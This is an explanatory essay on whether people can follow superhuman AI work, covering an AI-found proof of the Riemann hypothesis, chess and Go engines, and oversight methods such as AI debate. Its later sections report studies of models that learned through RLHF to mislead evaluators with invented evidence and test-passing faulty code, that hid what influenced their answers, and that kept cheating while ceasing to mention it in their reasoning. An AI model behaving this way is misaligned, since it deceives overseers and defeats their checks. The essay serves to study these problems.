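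Four days after the announcement, Buzzard told a reporter, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". James Maynard, who had found the Navier–Stokes proof hard to learn from, was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. When Sernau released the shortened version, no mathematician had read even that in full. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people, or at least Fields medallists, are starting to understand the argument, but names none of them. By early December, nobody seems to have said publicly that they had read the whole proof.

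Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years before they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Alpöge predicted that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Both could be right, because an AI system can do most of the work of shortening the code, as Claude did in under a week, but people still have to study what is left.

So far, the proof seems hard to understand because it is badly explained, not because it is too complex for anyone to master in a lifetime. Sernau's team removed more than 99 percent of the code and still proved the same theorems, so the original length was a poor measure of how complex the ideas are. The methods people have identified also come from existing branches of number theory. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Hardly anybody knows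 all of that well, so specialists may have to divide the proof among themselves. The central inequality might also be hard to follow even when it is explained well.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something people cannot share and understand is not a proof. Tymoczko made a similar complaint about the four-colour theorem, and Teller's reply to him also applies here, since the computer checks give people good reason to believe the theorem whether or not the code counts as a proof. Their objection is more convincing as a description of what mathematicians want from proofs. But "empty" seems too strong for a result that people began to explain the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for this problem, requires more than a successful computer check. According to Business Standard, its rules call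 for publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

### A human proof with reported problems

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Masullo wrote it without AI and had not planned to release it for another year. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months studying the draft. According to Torres, Vakil updated his post some eight hours after it went up, to say that readers using AI models had reported problems in the proof. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through the draft.

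Masullo's draft shows that being easier to read doesn't make a proof easier to trust. A person wrote it for other people, but its correctness was still in doubt after an expert had spent months on it. Alpöge's code had convinced most specialists within a day, although nobody could read it. The AI tools that found problems in Masullo's draft could also help people find mistakes in the long explanations of Alpöge's proof.

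### The first use of the ideas

Alpöge had predicted that his method would extend to other functions similar to the zeta function. On 29 November, nine days after his announcement, the company Axiom Math said it had extended the method to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems. According to Root.cz, an independent check the next day confirmed that the new Lean code compiles. But the code assumes three theorems from published papers as axioms, and people still have to confirm that it states them correctly.

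If the extension is right, somebody has already applied the proof's ideas to a new problem, which is the fifth level of following. It is much less clear how much anyone at Axiom Math understood. People can extend a method by giving an AI system a goal and letting Lean check the result, just as Sernau's team shortened the proof without reading all of it. Nobody has yet reworked and improved this proof as mathematicians did with the unit-distance result.

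## What people learned from superhuman chess and Go programs

Mathematicians have had only a few months to learn from important AI proofs. Chess players have had about half a century with programs that play parts of their game perfectly, and Go players have had a decade with programs that no professional can beat. Learning is also easier to detect in games, because a player who has picked up a new idea should choose better moves, and researchers can check those moves with a stronger program.

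### Endgame tables computed backwards

An endgame tablebase lists the best move in every chess position with a particular small set of pieces. A program computes it backwards from checkmate, which it can recognise without knowing anything about strategy. Suppose White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. Chess players name each square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8. The program then does the following:

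1. List every position and mark those where Black is in checkmate. In one of them, White's king is on b6, the rook is on h8 and Black's king is on b8.
2. Mark a position with White to move as a win if at least one move leads to a marked position. If the rook in the first example is on h1, White can move it to h8 and give checkmate, so White wins in one move.
3. Mark a position with Black to move as lost if Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a marked position. If Black's king is on a8, with White's king on b6 and the rook on h1, its only legal move is to b8. That leads to the position in step 2.
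4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass through the list marks nothing new. For example, if White's king starts on c6 and Black's on a8, White can move to b6 and reach the position in step 3, so White wins in two moves. Whatever remains unmarked is a draw.

The method takes a lot of memory but no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* traces it to Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis and describes a 1977 table for king and pawn against king with 98,304 entries (64 × 64 × 24, because each king has 64 squares and mirror images reduce the pawn's 48 squares to 24). Also in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs presented a program that played queen against rook from a table of four million positions (Michie 1985, *Human Window on the World*). By 2018, tables covered every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all.

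A tablebase contains the right move but no reason for it. Van Emden and Vellino compare using one to following the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room. Someone who knows no strategy can play perfectly by looking up each position, without learning any. Strong players often find the moves baffling too. A chess columnist in The Independent wrote that many tablebase endings "look like nothing on earth", especially those without pawns, because people rely on pawns to give a position structure.

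Even so, people can learn something by playing against a table. Walter Browne, a grandmaster who had won the US championship several times, bet Thompson that he could win with a queen against the table's rook. Perfect play would have won within 31 moves, and the rules allowed him 50 before a draw. He failed. After studying the ending for a few weeks, he tried again from a similar position and won by capturing the rook on the fiftieth move, though the table would have needed far fewer moves.

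### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a king and knight seemed able to hold out near a corner against a king and two bishops. Nobody found a win, so for more than a century chess books treated the ending as a draw if the defender could reach that position. Thompson's 1983 table showed that the bishops generally win, although they may need as many as 66 moves.

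The computer scientist Donald Michie wanted to know whether an expert could learn to play this ending from the table. John Roycroft, whom Michie considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied it, and Michie's group later tested him. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that Roycroft was "unable to master the entire domain" but achieved at least partial mastery.

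This result is hard to interpret because Roycroft was one person and the table was a very poor teaching tool. A table shows whether a position is won, how many moves the win takes and which move is best, but not what the player with the bishops is trying to achieve over the next ten moves. Roycroft could therefore understand the claim that the bishops win, have excellent reason to believe it and check any line of play, but he had to find the plan himself to understand why they win.

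The Dutch grandmaster Jan Timman later managed the practical part of the task. In 1992 he and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a tournament game in Linares in a position that could lead to this ending. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared with publications about the computer's analysis and won. His task was easier than Roycroft's because he needed only the positions that could arise from one game, and other people had already selected and explained some of the table's contents. But according to the same article, endgame databases had little effect on most grandmaster play, so Timman's success was unusual.

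Michie and Jean Hayes-Michie then studied a harder ending, two bishops against a queen, with around a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases, hoping to learn what concepts experts would use. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie suspected that the problem's complexity had awed the grandmasters. That may be right, but the ten who did not reply may just have been busy, so their silence is weak evidence of a limit on human understanding.

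### Michie's human window

Michie had a general explanation for why the tables were so hard to learn from. At one extreme, a program can play an ending by storing an answer for every position and calculating almost nothing. At the other, it can store only the rules of chess and calculate every possible continuation. People can't do either. They can't remember millions of separate entries, and even with only ten options per move, there are 10²⁰ ways to play the next twenty moves. Michie called the region between these extremes the "human window", where a method is compact enough for a person to remember and needs little enough calculation to use.

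In the endgame of king and pawn against king, a few short rules replace thousands of entries in the endgame table. For example, if White's pawn is on e4 and White's king reaches d6, e6 or f6, White can promote the pawn no matter whose turn it is, unless Black can capture the pawn at once. Similar rules cover most other squares the pawn could stand on. A beginner can learn them in an afternoon and see why they work, because a king in front of its pawn can force the other king aside.

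Van Emden and Vellino describe two ways to move a program into the window. One can start from a table, look for features shared by many positions with the same best move, and replace those entries with a rule. Or an expert can start from pure calculation and divide the ending into stages, each with its own goal, so that the program needs to look only a few moves ahead. They argue that these mixed methods also tend to be the cheapest to run, because using concepts that mean something to people avoids the need for either an enormous memory or an enormous amount of calculation.

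If they are right, an efficient superintelligence would itself benefit from using concepts rather than vast tables. But the most efficient method depends on the machine's memory and speed. A computer that can store a million rules and look thirty moves ahead may work most efficiently with concepts that no person could remember or apply.

Researchers have also tried to generate readable rules automatically. Alen Shapiro noted in his doctoral thesis that users found the rules produced by earlier programs opaque. He developed a more structured method that learned from a chess expert's examples and produced understandable rules that classified endgame positions correctly. However, his method relied on what the expert already knew, and readable rules are much harder to find for an ending that no expert understands. Six years after Timman's victory, Haworth and Velliste (1998), in *Chess Endgames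 and Neural Networks*, still described extracting knowledge from endgame databases as a challenge.

Michie was interested in the window partly for safety reasons. He and Hayes-Michie thought it dangerous to let computers control air traffic or warn of nuclear accidents unless people could interpret the computers' rules. They also noticed that experts can rarely put their skill into words. Experts teach apprentices mostly through well-chosen examples in a sensible order. This suggested that a machine could teach people a skill that neither the machine nor the people could describe.

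### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Three and a half decades later, a team at Google DeepMind and Oxford tried to do this with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Because it had not learned from human games, it might have found ideas that people had missed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

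AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a list of thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a way of weighting those numbers to get a single score. Their method works roughly like this, with two numbers instead of thousands:

1. Take a position and compare a line of play that AlphaZero prefers with one it considered and rejected.
2. Record the network's numbers after each move. Suppose they are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the preferred line, and (1, 3) and then (2, 2) in the rejected one.
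3. Find a simple weighting that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step. Here the first number is enough by itself, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2.
4. Look for other positions in which this score is high. They serve as examples of the concept.

The result is a score and a set of positions, with no name or description. It may also be meaningless, because with thousands of numbers and only a few moves to compare, some weighting will nearly always separate the two lines by chance. Schut and colleagues therefore needed a way to discard most of what they found.

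They first tested whether each concept was teachable, using an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as the student. They trained the student on some of the concept's example positions to choose the moves the finished program would choose, then tested it on other examples. If the concept is real, the student should improve more than it would after training on unrelated positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder as not new enough, judging by how well patterns from human games could describe them. About 17 of every thousand candidates passed both tests.

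The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of example positions. Next they saw those positions again with AlphaZero's choices and calculations. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set.

The improvement on new positions matters because the players couldn't have remembered the answers. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by luck only one time in 16. But Schut and colleagues describe no control group, such as grandmasters who studied unrelated positions between the two tests. The players may have improved partly because they got used to the kind of puzzle or learned that AlphaZero's answers tend to be surprising. Schut and colleagues also report a case in which the teaching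 failed.

The score measured agreement with AlphaZero shortly after the lesson. It doesn't show whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later or won more games with them. The results are decent evidence that they reached the fifth level of following, using ideas on new problems, at least for a short time and on positions chosen to suit the ideas. They are weaker evidence for the fourth level, grasping why something is true, because a strong player can recognise a type of move without being able to say why it works.

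The study appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. The journal's summary, reproduced in the blog post *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025), describes the concepts as "machine-unique knowledge" that grandmasters could learn. This description goes further than the evidence, because comparing a concept with human games can show that people have rarely played that way, but not that they didn't know the idea. A grandmaster may have understood it and considered it unsound.

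### Professional Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Other strong programs soon became available to professionals, who could use them to analyze any position. This created a natural experiment much larger than the study with four grandmasters.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The study measured the quality of each move by using a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice, then comparing the two. If the program's move gives a 55 percent chance and the professional's gives 52, the professional has lost three percentage points. The analysis required simulating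 58 billion game patterns, or about 10,000 for every human move.

Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves, defined as those nobody had played before in the recorded games, became more common after AlphaGo and also became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, but say only that AI "may have improved" human decisions.

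A rival explanation is that professionals simply memorise the programs' moves. The increase in novelty doesn't rule this out, because a move copied from a program still counts as new the first time it appears in a professional game. Memorising works best in the opening, since every game starts from the same empty board and early positions often recur. After fifty moves or so, players are nearly always in a position that is new to both them and their program, and they have to rely on something more general than memorised moves.

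*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 750,000 professional moves with a program's choices and also found that players improved and made fewer and smaller mistakes. They improved most early in the game, as one would expect if they were memorising openings. But people also find it hardest to judge moves by calculation in the opening, so they may have had more to learn there. Younger players improved more, as did players in countries with more exposure to AI. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, since a general rise in standards would not obviously favour those groups.

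One change in professional Go suggests that players learned ideas as well as moves. Teachers used to warn against invading a corner early at the "3-3 point", three lines in from both edges. The invader gains a small amount of territory, but the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board, which people considered more valuable. The programs often invaded early, and professionals began to do the same. They now generally say that earlier players overvalued the wall, and a player can apply this reasoning to walls elsewhere on the board. The programs gave no reasons, so professionals worked it out by studying games and win rates.

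Professionals improved for several years with programs they could consult at any time, but they still have no realistic chance of beating one in an even game. This is probably partly because a program can examine thousands of continuations before each move, which a person cannot do. A player might understand every idea behind a program's move and still be unable to find the next move.

### Whether choosing teachable concepts hides the rest

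Of AlphaZero's candidate concepts, 97.6 percent failed the teachability test. Many of these were probably accidental patterns in the network's numbers rather than superhuman ideas that people can't learn. Others may have been real ideas that the student program could not learn from a handful of examples, or that depended on an earlier idea it lacked. The student was also a neural network, so its failures are weak evidence of what a grandmaster could have learned.

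Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The grandmasters' success supports this only for the few concepts they were taught. The researchers had chosen those concepts because a weaker player could learn them from examples, so the experiment could hardly have revealed an idea too complicated to teach.

The endgame tables are not filtered this way. They contain every perfect move, including those that fit no known rule, so Roycroft's partial mastery may be a fairer sample of what happens when people are faced with everything a machine has found. But the tables include no explanations, and some of their wins may have no pattern that even a superintelligence could explain.

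A better experiment would include some of the concepts that the filter rejected. Researchers could first remove each concept from AlphaZero's network and see whether the program plays worse, which would identify the concepts it uses. They could then teach both accepted and rejected concepts to grandmasters, with a control group that studies unrelated positions. If the grandmasters learned the rejected concepts too, the filter would have been too strict. If they kept failing to learn concepts that AlphaZero uses, even with better examples and more time, that would be evidence that a machine can use knowledge people cannot learn.

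## Arguments that no program can check

A chess player who thinks she has learned something can use a stronger program to check whether her moves have improved. Most important decisions can't be checked this way. No program can certify that a military strategy will work, that a tax is fair or that a city should evacuate. If a superintelligence argued for one of these claims, people would have to judge the argument themselves.

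### Whether judging is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. One of his examples in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about twelve hours on it. When two committees judged the same papers separately, they agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept them.

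That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5 percent of the time, mostly on rejections. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right, since reviewers may overlook the same mistakes. The reviewers clearly do better than chance, but it is hard to say how much better.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks judging is often the hard part. His *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) responds to Paul Christiano, whose view is close to Leike's. Wentworth writes that if he picked an object in his house and researched it thoroughly, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he had never noticed. One example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It uses air from the room to carry heat away and blows that air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace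 it. A buyer who stands in front of the machine feels a cold breeze and doesn't think to check the gap under the door, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the problem.

Wentworth expects people who delegate work to AI to have the same trouble, since they won't know what to pay attention to. One commenter objected that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he had missed. Neither has counted cases, so it is unclear whose experience is more typical.

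The air conditioner example is also less one-sided than it seems. The leak is hard to notice, but once someone mentions it, the buyer can check for it by holding a strip of tissue paper by the door and seeing if the paper moves. People may therefore be able to judge many things they could not judge alone, if someone points out the right detail.

People can also refuse work they cannot judge. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program she finds confusing and ask for a simpler one. This helps only if a simpler version exists and she realises she hasn't understood the one she has.

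Leike himself names exceptions, where checking something is harder than producing it. For example, you can write your own signature more easily than you can tell whether a scribble is really yours. He also thinks that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, and that if nobody dares to run a program, finding a hidden flaw in it may be harder than rewriting it. In January 2026, when he was at Anthropic, he was more optimistic than ever about current AI systems. But he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", despite working on them for much of 2025, and that many current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what the systems produce.

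### Two systems arguing before a weaker judge

People could ask a second AI system to point out details they would miss. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

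In one of their examples, somebody asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument, rather than everything that could be said about the two places, until it reaches a question she can settle, such as how long a passport takes.

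The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting primes shows how this could work even when the judge could never do the whole task. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25.

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100, and the judge checks that these add up to 26.
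2. Bob knows that the second figure should be 10, so he challenges it. Alice now claims that there are 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100.
3. Bob challenges the 5, because there are only four: 79, 83, 89 and 97. After a few more rounds, Alice has to claim that some particular number, say 91, is prime.
4. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses.

For the primes up to a trillion, about forty rounds of halving are enough. In theory, with perfect players, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way. Interactive proofs cover the same class, but they rely on randomness rather than an opponent to catch a liar.

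A judge may be able to check a step in an argument without knowing what its words mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to one step about "functors" and "adjoints". If the debaters agree that functor F is the left adjoint of functor G, that G is unique, and that left adjoints are unique, the judge can see that F must be unique too. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they wonder whether people are good at this kind of checking and whether a debater could sneak in a statement that only looks logical.

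An informal question, such as whether to evacuate a city, may depend on river levels, a weather forecast, the age of a flood wall and the danger of moving hospital patients. Alice could summarise the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of it, but the judge may not be able to decide how much weight each part deserves by looking up a single fact. Irving and colleagues also acknowledge that people reason with many concepts they cannot make precise, and that judges may favour what they already believe.

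### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob beat Alice at counting primes because he knew which half of the range she was lying about. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, mostly about tricky physics questions, and found that an honest debater often doesn't know which part of an argument is wrong. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to find. *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

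For example, Lucas's test indicated that 2⁶⁷ − 1 had smaller factors long before Cole found them. Suppose that in the meantime Alice claims it is prime. If it isn't, it must have a factor below about 12.1 billion, so she divides the numbers from 2 up to that limit into a hundred ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. Bob knows that one is false, but if he has to guess which, he will almost certainly challenge a true one and lose.

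Alice may not know where the factor is either. In this case Bob could try to convince the judge that Lucas's test is reliable, but an argument about strategy or policy may have no such shortcut. The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob says there is a mistake somewhere in her argument, because Bob could say that about a correct argument too.

The problem gets worse as arguments get longer. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is about 37 percent. A judge could examine fifty steps, find nothing wrong and still have little reason to accept the conclusion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may be able to judge a short version of an argument that would be impossibly long if it were broken into steps a person can judge.

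In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win without an enormous amount of computing. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in steps that people can judge, so they lose the advantage of exploring only the part in dispute.

### Estimating the flaw instead of finding it

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's job. He no longer has to find the false claim. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. With 2⁶⁷ − 1, a simplified version would go like this:

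1. Alice claims that the number is prime because none of the hundred ranges contains a factor.
2. Bob says that exactly one of these hundred claims is false and that it could equally well be any of them. He therefore gives each claim a 99 percent chance of being true, but gives Alice's conclusion no chance at all.
3. Alice chooses a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Suppose she says that 99 percent is too low for the fortieth range.
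4. The judge finds out whether that range contains a factor. If it doesn't, the true figure is 100 percent and Alice wins one point. If it does, the true figure is 0 and she loses 99 points.

If Alice doesn't know where the factor is, she can expect to win one point 99 times out of 100 and lose 99 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing by hiding a mistake where neither side can find it. Bob is allowed somewhat more computing power than Alice, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this lets him produce estimates she cannot beat by more than a small amount on average. The real method narrows the dispute over several rounds, and a person judges only the last small claim.

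An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires two assumptions. The first is that she knows the answer to every question her argument breaks down into. The second is that her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority. If each study has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4 percent, even if the errors tend to occur together. Alice's argument about the hundred ranges is much less stable, because it fails if a single claim is false. Bob's estimates show that someone can have only a 1 percent doubt about each range and still be certain that her conclusion is false.

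Many mathematical proofs are like the hundred ranges, since one false step can ruin them. Bob could defeat a correct proof of this kind by expressing a little doubt about every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tolerate this because they would rather reject a true argument than accept a false one, and because an honest Alice needs only one stable way of presenting her case. The method may therefore suit an argument from many independent studies better than a long chain of deductions. But a superintelligence's best reason for a policy might be such a chain, and people would then have to do without that reason or trust it on other grounds.

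The method can also require a lot of computing power. The amount that the theorem allows Bob grows roughly eightfold with each additional claim he has to estimate at once, so Alice would need to present a few claims at a time rather than a hundred. The theorem also assumes that the human judge can answer the final question correctly, an assumption that Irving and colleagues worried about in 2018.

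An earlier preprint of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem that even specialists in catching hidden flaws had overlooked in their own argument. The preprint defined stability in a way that didn't work. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the problem.

### Experiments with human judges

Irving and colleagues first tested debate with a program as the judge. The program, a neural network, had to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit and took turns choosing pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent. Part of this gain may come from having two digits to choose between instead of ten. The network was right 74.4 percent of the time when it considered all ten digits and the dishonest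 debater did not have to commit to one.

Experiments with people have mostly used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help the judges. Michael and colleagues tried longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Human debaters argued for two different answers and could quote from the story, while the judge asked questions and decided when to stop. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

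Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they answered without help. The judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result for AI judges when the debaters were trained by debating copies of themselves.

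People judging claims about a story they have never read have no prior opinion to defend. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had opinions, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judgements were 4 to 10 percent more accurate with a debate between AI systems than with a single AI adviser. On the COVID-19 claims, debates helped sceptics, but they helped people with mainstream beliefs considerably more. Prior beliefs therefore seem to limit what a debate can achieve.

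These results are good evidence that an opponent helps people resist a misleading expert, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the judges in the story experiments lacked information rather than ability. Anybody who had read the story could have answered the questions, and an accurate quotation could often settle the dispute. A person listening to a superintelligence might have all the relevant facts and still not see what follows from them. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used AI judges and included tasks where the debaters' only advantage over the judge was greater ability. On those tasks, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

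A judge can also reach a correct verdict without understanding the answer. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Samuel Bowman said he hoped that when people rely on an answer, it would be because "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". A judge who follows one branch of an argument to a passport office or a line in a story gets good reason to believe the answer, which is the second level of following. To understand why the answer is true, she may also need the branches that the debaters never discussed.

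### Training AI systems to be easier to check

AI developers can also train a system to write for a weaker reader. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small language model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then rewarded a much larger model for solutions that the small model accepted, which had to be correct when it played a "helpful" prover and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. They repeated this for several rounds, so the small model became harder to fool and the helpful prover had to become clearer.

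The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. So whether a system was trained to be clear to a weaker machine or to fool it, the training had the same effect on people. When the researchers instead rewarded the large model only for correct answers, people found its solutions harder to judge.

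The model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only to be correct. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found a similar tradeoff in 2025 with its R1 model. An earlier version, which the company had rewarded mainly for correct answers, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages. Rewarding the model for sticking to one language made its reasoning more readable but slightly reduced its performance.

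If training for readability continues to reduce accuracy, companies that compete on accuracy will have a reason to accept less readable systems. But the loss may come from making one model both solve problems and write readable solutions. A developer could use one system to solve the problem and train another to rewrite the solution for people, much as Rubinstein, Holtz and others are doing for the Riemann proof. The people in Kirchner's experiment checked solutions to problems they could have solved themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that training would make a superhuman argument readable.

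### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Kirchner and colleagues knew which solutions were correct. On questions with no known answer, developers often reward a system when people approve of what it writes. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A system trained this way may learn to win approval instead of being right. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about stories and to programming problems, and compared its answers before and after RLHF.

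The training made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the stories and 18.3 points on the programs. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests the evaluators tried. Nobody had instructed it to mislead people. With a few hours per answer, the evaluators might have caught most of these mistakes, but people will rarely have that long to check everything an AI system produces.

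Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, measured how persuasive 19 language models were in political discussions with nearly 77,000 people, and checked the accuracy of more than 460,000 claims the models made. The models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information. But the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

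By June 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, according to *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* by Hackenburg and colleagues. If a system can persuade people whether or not it is right, then persuading them is poor evidence that it is right, though its argument may still be true.

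This seems to conflict with Khan's finding that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers. The difference is probably that those judges heard an equally skilled opponent on every question. Someone who hears only one superintelligence is worse off than someone who hears two argue, provided that the two are really trying to beat each other rather than cooperating.

### Explanations that leave out the real reason

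An explanation may also be quite different from what led the system to its answer. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, the reasoning looked like an independent argument for the answer.

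Newer systems may do better or worse, and developers cannot fix the problem just by punishing bad reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it.

A mismatch can also be harmless. Another team at Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of its network estimated the total, while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The network didn't get the answer that way, but the method is valid, and anyone who checks it has good reason to believe the total.

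Mathematicians do much the same when they publish a tidy proof instead of the messy route that led to it. Readers only need the proof to work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper also differed from its Lean code in places, but readers could still check each separately.

Arguments about policy are different because nobody can list everything relevant. Suppose a system recommends evacuating a city and gives five accurate reasons, but the recommendation came from training that penalized it heavily for missed disasters and hardly at all for false alarms. People could confirm all five reasons and still be misled, because the system might have found five equally accurate reasons to stay. A second system arguing against evacuation could supply those reasons, but it might not be able to tell people what produced the first system's recommendation.

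### The feeling of understanding

A listener who accepts only what she feels she has understood still risks being misled, because people can overestimate their own understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and locks. The participants then wrote a detailed explanation of how each device works and rated themselves again. Most had trouble with the explanation, and their ratings fell.

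Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People were overconfident mostly about their ability to explain how things work. They were much better at judging whether they knew facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as how to bake biscuits. One likely reason is that someone who has seen the parts of a lock, and can say what each does, mistakes this for knowing how they work together.

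None of the participants had just listened to an expert when they first rated themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how people would rate themselves after a superintelligence's explanation. A good explanation might correct the illusion, but a fluent one might strengthen it, because the listener can agree with every sentence without having to supply a missing step. Mathematics students often find a lecture perfectly clear, then discover when they try the exercises that they can't supply the steps themselves.

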